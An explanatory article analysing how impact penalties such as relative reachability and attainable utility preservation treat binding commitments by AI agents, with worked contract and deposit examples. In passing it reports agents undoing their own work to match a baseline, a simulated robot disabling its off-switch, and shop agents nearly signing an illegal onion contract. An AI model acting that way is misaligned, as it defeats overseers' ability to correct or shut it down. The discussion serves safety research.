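# Would impact penalties stop an AI from making binding commitments?

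## What impact penalties measure and what a binding commitment is

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent's actions open or close possibilities in the world around it. Researchers proposed such penalties because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its way. A general penalty on large or irreversible changes gives it a reason, even if its designers never considered the vase. The two best-known versions are relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP).

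A binding commitment is a step by which an agent removes or penalises some of its own later choices so that others can rely on the rest. Contracts and deposits are examples, and they are useful because they are hard to undo. Suppose an AI agent signs an irreversible agreement on behalf of a company. The company is its principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, and may later want to correct or countermand it. Should a penalty on irreversible change apply to the signature? The signature closes off options, which the penalty is meant to discourage, but the other side would probably not have agreed to anything if the agent had stayed free to withdraw. No published study appears to have applied the standard impact penalty formulas to commitments as such, so an answer has to start from the formulas themselves.

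The question is practical because agents already take steps of this kind. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 software tools that AI agents can call into five classes by how reversible their effects are. Their draft labels put 115 of the tools in the top class, which includes disclosures to outsiders that no backup can undo. They count a change as exactly restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the actor can write it back without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. A signed agreement fails the last requirement because it is meant to get a counterparty, the outside party to whom the agent addresses a promise or a threat, to act on it.

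### Reward, penalty and baseline

Both formulas assume a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state of the world $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, where a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. One of the available actions is the no-op, $\varnothing$, which means doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

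They write the penalised reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, which is compared with the actual state. The function $d$ measures the deviation between the two, and $\beta$ is the weight the designer puts on that deviation.

An agent will still take a penalized action if the reward outweighs the weighted penalty. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase and an omelette. Walking through the vase saves the agent a few steps, so a moderate penalty is enough to make it walk around. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the reward for making one can outweigh the same penalty. A commitment that the task requires is closer to breaking the eggs, so whether the agent makes it depends on the size of $d$ and the designer's choice of $\beta$. The usual advice is to start with a high $\beta$ and lower it until the agent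 does something useful, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

The obvious baseline is the starting state, but it fails when anything besides the agent can change the world. In a small grid world that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. But eating the sushi is irreversible and takes the world away from its starting state, so with this baseline, agents under either kind of penalty lifted the sushi off the belt. This fault is called interference, meaning that the agent blocks changes it did not cause.

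A natural fix is to use the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in had the agent never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline creates a different problem on a second belt, which carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns its reward by lifting the vase to safety. Had the agent never acted, the vase would have broken, so every further moment with the vase intact counts as a deviation. Several of the tested agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Undoing its own work in this way to get back to the baseline is called offsetting.

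*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop this. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Each action incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it, and doing nothing never incurs a penalty. In experiments by Krakovna's group, every penalty with this baseline produced good behavior on both belts.

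The stepwise baseline has a drawback, though, which the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) illustrates with two examples. In the first, an agent opens the front door on its way to the shop. From the next step on, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to close it. In the second, the agent accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It receives the penalty for the coming accident when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later, and by the time braking matters the collision is already part of the baseline. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the incentive for good offsetting as well as bad. Similarly, an agent that signs a binding commitment receives the whole penalty when it signs. Being bound is then part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to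 seek a release.

### Two measures of lost ability

Relative reachability builds on the ease of getting from one state $x$ to another state $y$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that the policy needs to get from $x$ to $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount on slow routes. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ speed stops mattering and $R$ is just the best achievable chance of ever arriving. The penalty is then

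$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states and $|S|$ is their number. For every state $s$, the formula takes the reachability of $s$ from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from where the agent actually is. It keeps the difference if it is a loss, replaces it with zero if it is a gain, and averages the results.

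If we ignore everything else, a room with $n$ vases, each either intact or broken, has $2^n$ possible states, and the agent can initially reach all of them. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking one vase gives a penalty of 1/2, because the half of the states in which that vase is intact can no longer be reached. Breaking two gives 3/4, and breaking $k$ gives $1 - 2^{-k}$. An older measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, gave the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. RR improves on this by penalizing each additional broken vase, but each adds only half as much as the one before. The penalty would grow in the same way for an agent that gave up one yes-or-no choice after another.

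AUP replaces the list of states with a list of goals. An auxiliary reward is a goal that the designer does not ask the agent to pursue and uses only to measure what it could achieve. Turner and colleagues define the agent's new reward, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$r_{AUP}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted total of auxiliary reward $i$ that the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the same total if the agent first did nothing for one step, so the stepwise baseline is built in. The numerator adds up how much the action changes each of these totals, in either direction. The denominator is the scale term, the agent's total ability after a no-op. Dividing by it stops the result from depending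 on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which must be positive for this version to work. The weight $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$.

The scale term also makes the penalty easy to interpret, because an action that ends all further auxiliary reward has a scaled penalty of exactly 1. In the grid worlds Turner's group tested, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent lost all further auxiliary reward. The net reward for finishing was therefore $1 - \lambda$, and agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished. The auxiliary goals can be almost anything. The experiments drew them at random, thirty by default, and in one environment five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

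Besides the difference between states and goals, the formulas differ in how they treat gains in ability. RR as written is a decrease-only penalty, which counts only lost ability, while AUP is an absolute penalty, which counts gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues show that this choice is independent of the others, so one can build an absolute RR or a decrease-only AUP. Turner and colleagues argue for penalising gains because an agent that expects its designers to shut it down becomes more able by escaping shutdown. A decrease-only penalty doesn't discourage this, and in their experiment it failed to stop a simulated robot from disabling its off-switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that an absolute penalty also hinders more of the changes that people want.

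A commitment usually brings both losses and gains. Signing an agreement rules out states in which the money went elsewhere and makes states in which the counterparty delivers reachable. Neither formula lets the gains offset the losses. RR sets each gain to zero before averaging, and AUP adds it to the penalty. Offsetting would hide some side effects. An agent could swap the sushi on the belt for a vase and keep as much overall control over the future as before, so a penalty on total lost control would not detect the loss of the sushi. But ignoring or penalizing gains is awkward for commitments, because the usual reason to sign is to exchange some options for better ones.

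### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Comparing two states one step apart misses anything that takes time. If the agent puts a vase on the moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and once it breaks, the breakage belongs to the baseline. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. One rollout starts from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two. Turner's group make the comparison at a single later time step. Krakovna's group sum over all of them, with what they call the rollout value:

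$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

In this formula, $I^k(s)$ is the state reached from $s$ after $k$ no-ops in a deterministic environment. $V_x$ is the value that the penalty tracks, either the reachability of state $x$ or the attainable total of auxiliary reward $x$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty then uses $RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t)$ in place of the plain difference.

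Suppose the vase on the belt will break after two steps, and the agent can save it at any time until then. The reachability of "vase intact" is 1 for the first two terms of the sum and 0 for all later ones, so the rollout value is $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1-\gamma^2$. In the baseline, where the vase never went on the belt, the value is 1, so the measured loss is $\gamma^2$. In general, a loss that arrives after $k$ steps counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a forfeit due after 300 steps counts about a twentieth as much as an immediate one.

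The measured impact depends heavily on the assumption that the agent does nothing from now on. Lindner and colleagues object that such a rollout lets an agent start something, such as a jump, but not plan how to finish it, such as the landing. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. Doing nothing may also be unsafe, since a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will crash. Promises raise the same problem, because most of them require the agent to do something later, and in an inaction rollout it never does.

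### Binding commitments

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. The two parts of this definition correspond to the hard and soft commitment devices in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). Hard devices remove actions from the agent's choices, as when a general burns the boats behind an invading army. Soft devices, such as penalty clauses, attach a cost to actions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States could assure rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI, similarly distinguishes foreclosure guarantees, which remove an option, from costly signals.

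A hard device makes some states unreachable, and RR will register it. A soft device may leave every state reachable but impose a loss for reaching some of them, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that reachability ignores how much reward the agent gives up on the way to a state. RR can therefore score a ruinous penalty clause at zero unless the states record how much money the agent has left. AUP will register the clause if some of the auxiliary rewards depend on the money.

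Commitments also differ in who has to agree and in what triggers them. A unilateral commitment needs only the agent itself, while a multilateral one, such as a legal contract, takes effect when several parties consent. An unconditional commitment fixes an action whatever happens, while a conditional one ties the action to events or to what others do. Dafoe's group suggest that commitments that are both unilateral and unconditional may be the easiest to make, since the agent needs only a way to change its own incentives or options. Perhaps the most common way is to take a step that is hard to reverse, as a large firm does when it commits to a technical standard. Conditional commitments are harder to construct but can achieve more.

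The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 point each, even if they talk beforehand. If one player binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, the other defects and gets 5 points. But if it can bind itself to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect otherwise, the other player gets 3 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

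The commitment worked there because it removed an option. Before the first player bound itself, it could have gained 2 points by answering cooperation with defection, so the other player had good reason to expect that. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that limiting one's own options can be an advantage, and adds that the limit helps only if the other side believes in it. A promise that the agent could freely drop would easily pass an impact penalty, but a sceptical counterparty would offer little in return for it.

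The same mechanism also works for threats. Hammond's group describe the ability to make commitments as dual-use. For example, ransomware victims are more willing to pay an attacker who can credibly commit to restoring their data. Another example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order one. It deterred attack because it was so hard to call off, which also meant a false alarm could have been catastrophic. They add that some commitments made by AI agents may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a motive to hand such commitments over to machines.

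### The agent's options and the principal's

Every term in RR and AUP, whether the reachability $R$ or an auxiliary total $Q_i$, is a maximum over what the agent could do. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls such measures indexical, meaning that they define impact by what one particular agent can attain and not by what happens in the world. The principal appears in these formulas only as part of the agent's surroundings.

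The designers of AUP had a reason for this. Turner and colleagues describe an iterated game in which people write a reward function, watch the agent, correct the reward function and let the agent continue. If the agent has kept its ability to pursue many goals, it has probably kept the ability to pursue the corrected one, and its principal can get there by redirecting it. The agent's options stand in for the principal's for as long as the principal can still give the orders. (One alternative is to build the objective on human power directly, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does.)

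A binding commitment can affect the agent's options and the company's options differently. If an agent enters an agreement that only it can revoke, with a key the company doesn't have, the agent can still reach every state it could reach before. RR is therefore at or near zero, and an absolute penalty would rise only if losing the company's veto made the agent itself more able, even though the company can no longer cancel the agreement. If the agent instead locks itself out of a spending account to which the finance director keeps full access, it loses many options and is penalized under either formula, while the company can still do everything it could do before.

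## A purchasing agent signs a contract it cannot cancel

Suppose a company needs a machine part and leaves the purchase to an AI agent. A supplier has a standard part in stock that would work passably. A custom part would work better, but the supplier would first have to pay for tooling it can't use for any other customer, and it won't start until the buyer is contractually bound to pay. The figures in this invented example come from applying the published formulas.

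The agent can be in one of five states. It starts out undecided. From there it can buy the standard part, close the file with nothing bought, or sign a contract that it cannot cancel. Once it signs, it is bound and can only wait or take delivery of the custom part. The three outcomes (standard part, custom part, nothing) are final.

Signing rules out the threat that the buyer will walk away once the supplier has paid for the tooling. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues explain in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) that ruling out a threat can lead others to cooperate.

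### What signing costs

| State | States the agent can still reach | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | All five | 5 |
| Bound | Bound, custom part bought | 2 |
| Standard part bought | Only itself | 1 |
| Nothing bought | Only itself | 1 |
| Custom part bought | Only itself | 1 |

Under RR with undiscounted reachability and the stepwise baseline, signing is compared with staying undecided, which is what happens if the agent does nothing. Signing makes three of the five states unreachable (undecided, standard part bought, nothing bought), so the penalty is 3/5. When the agent later takes delivery, the baseline is the bound state. Only that state becomes unreachable, so the penalty is 1/5. Buying the standard part at once makes four states unreachable, for a penalty of 4/5. Closing the file also has a penalty of 4/5, and only staying undecided has none.

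In this example, AUP has no discounting and one auxiliary reward per final outcome, worth 1 if that outcome occurs. An undecided agent can still bring about any of the three outcomes, so the scale term is 3. Signing reduces two of the three attainable totals from 1 to 0, which gives a penalty of 2/3. Buying the standard part gives the same penalty. Taking delivery after signing adds no penalty, because the custom part was the only outcome left.

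So neither formula gives the contract a larger penalty than taking a part off the shelf. Although nobody can cancel the contract, a completed purchase is just as final in this example.

### Why the two routes cost the same

RR penalizes signing by 3/5 and taking delivery by 1/5, for a total of 4/5, the same as the penalty for buying the standard part. Let $\rho(s)$ be the share of all states the agent can reach from state $s$, which is 1 for the undecided state, 2/5 for the bound state and 1/5 for each outcome. The totals match because both routes lower $\rho$ from 1 to 1/5.

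The example is static, meaning that nothing changes unless the agent acts. A no-op in $s_t$ therefore leads back to $s_t$, and the stepwise baseline for any action is the state in which the agent took it. Inaction rollouts make no difference, since every state in the rollout is the same. The example is also deterministic, so any state that the agent can reach from $s_{t+1}$ was already within reach from $s_t$, by way of $s_{t+1}$. Reachability can fall or stay the same, but it can never rise. The formula has no gains to set to zero, and the penalty for each step is simply

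$$d_{RR}(s_{t+1};\, s_t) = \rho(s_t) - \rho(s_{t+1})$$

When we add up the steps, everything between the first state and the last cancels out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\rho(s_t) - \rho(s_{t+1})\big) = \rho(s_0) - \rho(s_T)$$

This sum telescopes, meaning that the total depends only on where the agent starts and where it ends up. The contract therefore adds nothing to the penalty for finishing the task, but it moves three quarters of that penalty forward to the moment of signing.

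AUP gives equal totals here too, but its penalties do not telescope in general, because the scale term shrinks as options disappear. Suppose the agent first signs a letter of intent that rules out buying nothing, and only later chooses between the two parts. The letter incurs a penalty of 1/3 and reduces the scale term from 3 to 2, so the later choice incurs a penalty of 1/2. The total is 5/6, compared with 2/3 for choosing directly. AUP therefore penalizes giving up options in stages more than giving them up all at once, which is awkward for an agent that negotiates.

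### Paying early

Equal totals do not make the two routes equally attractive, because the agent discounts later rewards and penalties. Let the custom part be worth a reward of 1, let the weight $\beta$ be 0.6, and let each step of delay multiply returns by 0.9. Delivery comes after ten steps. (The calendar is not part of the state, so waiting changes nothing and costs nothing.)

Imagine first that the supplier would make the part without a prior commitment, and that the agent could simply buy it at step ten. The reward and the whole penalty would then fall on the same step:

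$$0.9^{10} \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.8) \approx +0.18$$

If the agent has to sign at the start, it incurs most of the penalty at full value and receives the reward at about a third of its value:

$$-0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.9^{10} \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.2) \approx -0.05$$

The part, the delivery date and the total penalty are the same, but now the agent does better by staying undecided forever. AUP with the same weight gives about +0.21 and −0.05. Under RR, the contract is worth signing if delivery takes eight steps but not if it takes nine.

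Lowering the penalty's weight would help, but the same weight applies to everything else the agent does. The purchase is worthwhile at any weight below 1.25 without a prior commitment, but only below about 0.52 with one. A designer who wants the agent to sign this contract must therefore accept less than half as much protection against broken vases.

Another remedy is to change when the penalty applies. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proves that the size of its penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the penalty for a step is $\gamma$ times the distance from the baseline after the step, minus the distance before it. These terms also telescope when discounted and summed. If the distance is the share of states lost since the start, the custom part is worth about +0.20 whether or not the agent signs early.

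The drawback is that the formula gradually reverses the penalty for signing while the agent waits, and an agent that stayed bound forever without taking delivery would have the whole penalty reversed. The construction is close to potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding rewards to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this kind of shaping doesn't change how policies rank by their returns. A penalty with the same property would not restrain the agent. Griffin's version still does because the impact of the final state remains in the sum.

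### No credit for the supplier's response

The agent signs to get the supplier to build the part, yet none of the figures above include a benefit for that. This is because reachability is a maximum over everything the agent could do, and an undecided agent can still sign. The custom part therefore counts as fully reachable before the agent has committed to anything. Signing uses up that ability and adds no reachability. RR sets gains to zero, but that has no effect in this example because there is no gain to discard.

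With a reachability discount of 0.99, which makes slower routes count for less, signing raises the reachability of the custom part from 0.98 to 0.99, because delivery is now one step away instead of two. RR does not count this gain, and the total penalty is 0.796 for the contract route and 0.792 for the standard part.

The gain is much larger if the agent must sign now or lose the supplier's offer. Doing nothing then leads to a sixth state, in which the agent is still undecided but can no longer get the custom part. RR does not count this gain, and its penalty is 1/2 for signing and 1/3 for buying the standard part. AUP adds the gain to the penalty. Its scale term is now 2 because only two outcomes remain after a no-op. Signing changes all three auxiliary totals, so its penalty is 3/2, compared with 1/2 for buying the standard part. AUP thus penalizes accepting an offer with a deadline three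 times as much as the ordinary purchase, partly because accepting it achieves something that waiting would not.

Lindner and colleagues object that impact penalties discourage good side effects as well as bad ones. If an agent found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its job, we would want it to do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. The contract is a harder case because the benefit is the task itself, so it has to be counted through the reward, which arrives ten steps late.

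### A free right to cancel

Suppose the contract lets the agent cancel at any time without cost. After signing, the agent can still return to the undecided state and reach every other state from there, so the RR penalty for signing is zero. The total penalty is still 4/5, but all of it now applies at delivery. If the supplier went ahead anyway, the contract would be worth +0.18 to the agent, the same as a purchase without commitment.

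But the supplier wouldn't go ahead, because a free right to cancel brings back the risk of losing the customer after paying for the tooling. Under undiscounted RR, that right removes the penalty for signing, but it also makes the signature worthless to the supplier.

A cancellation fee lies in between. A large enough fee may satisfy the supplier, since the agent would lose more by cancelling than by taking the part. Undiscounted RR still gives a penalty of zero unless the states record money, because reachability does not depend on what the route costs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for reward costs, which would count a heavy fee as a partial loss of the other outcomes and make the penalty rise with the fee. The same term is relevant to deposits that an agent forfeits.

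A cruder approach is to limit how much time and money reversing an action may take. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about underwriting the actions of AI agents, includes legal commitments among the external conditions that an action can change. It defines a side effect as a change that differs from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and that the agent alone cannot freely and instantly reverse within agreed limits of time and cost. Signing a contract with a ruinous cancellation fee would therefore count as a side effect, but signing one with a trivial fee might not. A person who knows what the company can afford has to set the cost limit.

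Even a free cancellation may not restore everything. If the agent cancels after the supplier has begun work, the agent returns to where it started, but the supplier is left with useless tooling. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem when they tested undo procedures for databases. Deleting a table that an agent had created made the database look as it had before, but erased a row that another user had since added. In the five-state example, RR would give the cancellation a penalty of zero, since the supplier's losses do not reduce what the agent can reach.

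### The future-tasks approach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason why lost options matter at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. They replace the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete an unknown later task. For each possible goal state $i$, let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps that the best policy needs to get there from $s$. The bonus at time $t$ is

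$$r_{aux}(s_t, s'_t) = \beta\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\, N_i(s'_t))}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that goal $i$ is the next task, and the paper treats all goals as equally likely. $D(s_t)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, as if each step had a $1-\gamma$ chance of being the last. The state $s'_t$ comes from the inaction baseline, not the stepwise one.

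Because of the maximum in the exponent, the agent receives the bonus only when both it, starting from $s_t$, and a reference agent, starting from $s'_t$, have reached the goal. The agent therefore gains nothing from goals the reference agent could not reach, and has no reason to take sushi away from a diner to keep "sushi intact" available. In a deterministic world, the bonus provably creates the same incentives as RR.

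In the contract example, the reference agent stays undecided throughout. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average over the five goals is 0.90 for an undecided agent and 0.34 for a bound one. After the purchase, the average is 0.18 for the standard part and 0.16 for the custom part. The custom part's average is lower only because that part was two steps away at the start.

So the agent forgoes $0.56 \times (1-\gamma)\beta$ in every step while the contract runs. Over ten steps, with discounting and a weight of 0.6, this comes to about 0.20, compared with a penalty of 0.23 for early payment under stepwise RR. The future-tasks approach spreads the loss from being bound over time but hardly reduces it.

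The bonus does change the agent's incentives after it signs. Under the stepwise baseline, a bound agent has no incentive to get out of the contract. Here, it gets a smaller bonus at every step than an undecided agent would, so it would benefit from being released. The company may like that, but a supplier that knew how the agent worked would have reason to draft the contract more tightly.

In their grid-world experiments, Krakovna and colleagues set the weight to the highest value that still let the agent finish its task. In one puzzle, the agent had to collect coins, which vanish when collected, without pushing boxes into positions from which it could not retrieve them. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state lost that reward with the first coin, then pushed the boxes wherever was quickest. The exact version of the future-tasks agent collected the coins and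 left every box movable. The approach can therefore permit an irreversible step that the task needs while discouraging others. But none of the puzzles required the agent to take that step long before the reward, and this delay is what causes the problem with the contract.

### Which states count, and how much

All the RR figures so far give every state the same weight, so they depend on how finely the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the supplier stocks twenty standard parts instead of one. There are now 24 states, and signing makes 22 of them unreachable. With the other numbers unchanged, the value of the contract falls from −0.05 to −0.21. The contract is the same, and the company may have no use for the other nineteen parts.

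Dividing the world too coarsely causes the opposite error. In the games that Zhu and colleagues study, agents propose actions, decide whether to commit and then act, and the next state depends on the actions but not on the promises. RR computed on those states would penalize only the actions that carry out a promise, not the promise itself.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, possibly learned from human feedback. If the three outcomes get a weight of 1/3 each and the undecided and bound states get 0, the penalty is 2/3 for signing and 0 for delivery, the same as under AUP. If the custom part gets 0.8 and the other two outcomes get 0.1 each, the penalty for signing is only 0.2. The contract is then worth about +0.23 to the agent, so it signs.

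But somebody has to supply the weights, and they bring back part of the list that impact penalties were meant to replace. Leaving them out is also risky. For example, if an agent running a chemical plant is penalized according to the mass of its waste, it may choose a process that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a large amount of oxygen. Lindner and colleagues, who give this example, consider how to specify the value of side effects an unsolved problem.

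### Lost options are what the penalty is for

The formulas may handle the contract correctly. Turner and colleagues designed AUP to keep later correction possible, and a non-cancellable contract for the wrong part would make correction futile. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and uses AUP to penalise any first move that permanently removes future options, as signing the contract plainly does.

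Mistakes of this kind are plausible. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), AI agents ran a small shop in the company's offices. An employee asked the shopkeeping agent for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a fixed price. A second agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Both were ready to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and the second agent dropped the plan. The correction worked because nobody had signed yet. Anthropic had also not given the shopkeeping agent a payment interface, so that it would always check with a person before buying.

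This makes the penalty for paying early easier to defend. If the company changes its mind at step five, an agent that waits until step ten to buy can still respond, but an agent that is already bound can't unless the company has its own way out of the contract. Being bound for longer is a loss of control, and 0.23 is one estimate of its size.

On this view, the reward has to justify signing. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the penalty weight as the designer's belief about how far the reward may be misspecified. A designer who chooses a weight of 0.6 and sets the reward at 1 has in effect decided that this custom part is not worth being bound for ten steps. If the reward were 1.16, the agent would sign. The defence works well for a company that has considered the contract in advance and can say what the part is worth to it. It is weaker for an agent that meets such offers every day,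 because its designers would have to anticipate the value of each commitment. In cases they had not considered, the weight they chose to guard against accidents would determine whether the agent signs.

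## A deposit forfeited by inaction and a threat never carried out

The purchasing agent's contract removed options, but many commercial commitments leave them open and rely on someone else to make a broken promise expensive. A court can order compensation, and an escrow holder keeps one party's money until the other has done its part. An assurance contract, the arrangement behind the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, collects people's pledges only if enough others pledge too. Impact penalties have trouble with such arrangements because the eventual loss depends on what the agent does later or what someone else does.

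### Who enforces an AI agent's promises

The law does not generally treat an AI agent as a legal person answerable for a breach, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) note in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Even if it did, a legal obligation alone would not give the agent a reason to care. The people or companies behind the agent may still be liable. According to Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, the agency-law scholar Deborah DeMott regards such software as its user's instrument, however autonomously it operates. Air Canada tried to avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot was more than a tool, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin recounts in *Agentic Commerce: Can the Law of Contract Adapt?* Another option may come from Delaware, which is proposing a type of corporate entity designed for autonomous agents, according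 to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026).

For now, a court can usually reach the company's money but not the agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes using smart contracts instead. These are blockchain programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically, so they can serve as agreement, escrow holder and court. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also expect software to be more fruitful in the short term, because nobody knows how reliably agents built on language models respond to legal threats. But code needs a dependable digital source for facts such as the condition of a building, and an agent that misunderstands its user might commit money to a project the user doesn't support. Chan's group therefore also want ways to undo agents' actions, although they concede that merchants would struggle to predict demand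 if customers' agents could reverse their orders.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow between agents. The client puts money into escrow, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator named at the start either releases the money to the provider or returns it to the client. Once the provider has submitted its work, the client can't take the money back on its own unless it is also the evaluator. If nobody has settled the job by its expiry date, the client can get a full refund.

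Ciliberto and colleagues' system also restricts what the agent can do during the task. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and may send the passport only to the consulate. Before each action, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects these clauses, and a program called the Airlock carries it out only if the proof is correct. The agency gets a separate €300 from escrow when its agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass. The guarantees hold even for a malicious agent, as long as the Airlock and its descriptions of the tools are sound.

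In these arrangements the client puts up the money, and an unreliable provider at worst earns nothing. A developer who took part in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* therefore built AgentBond, which requires an agent to post a performance bond from its own wallet before it accepts work.

In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), the operator's bond instead pays for damage that remains after a permitted action goes wrong and the system tries to repair it, such as rows still missing from a database after a restore. The bond doesn't cover data leaks or irreversible transfers, because nobody can put a credible limit on the damage in advance. In a database simulation, the bond reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow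 run by one platform did equally well. The blockchain version, which runs on a test network, only removes the need to trust that platform.

### A promise that costs nothing to keep

Suppose an agent promises to deliver some goods and puts down a deposit, which it loses unless it delivers within five steps. It has the goods and can deliver them at any time. One auxiliary reward is 1 while the agent can still get its deposit back and 0 after that. (Both this example and the later one about a threat are invented.)

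In an inaction rollout, an agent that never lodged the deposit keeps its money, so the rollout value is 1. An agent that did lodge it misses the deadline. With a discount of 0.9, its rollout value is

$$(1-0.9)\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+0.9^4) = 1-0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

The penalty for paying the deposit is the difference, $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, even though the deposit costs the agent nothing if the agent delivers. RR would treat each state in which the agent holds the money the same way.

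If the agent delivers at the next step, the money is safe and the rollout value returns to 1. If it had done nothing, it would have had four steps left and a rollout value of $1-0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. AUP counts gains as well as losses, so it adds a penalty of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ (leaving out its scale term) for keeping the promise. A decrease-only penalty doesn't count the gain, so it adds nothing.

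Delivering later doesn't reduce the agent's total penalty. The penalty for delivery rises as the deadline approaches, reaching 1 at the last step, but the agent also discounts later penalties. If it discounts them at the same rate, the two effects cancel, and keeping the promise adds another 0.59 whenever it delivers, as valued when it lodges the deposit.

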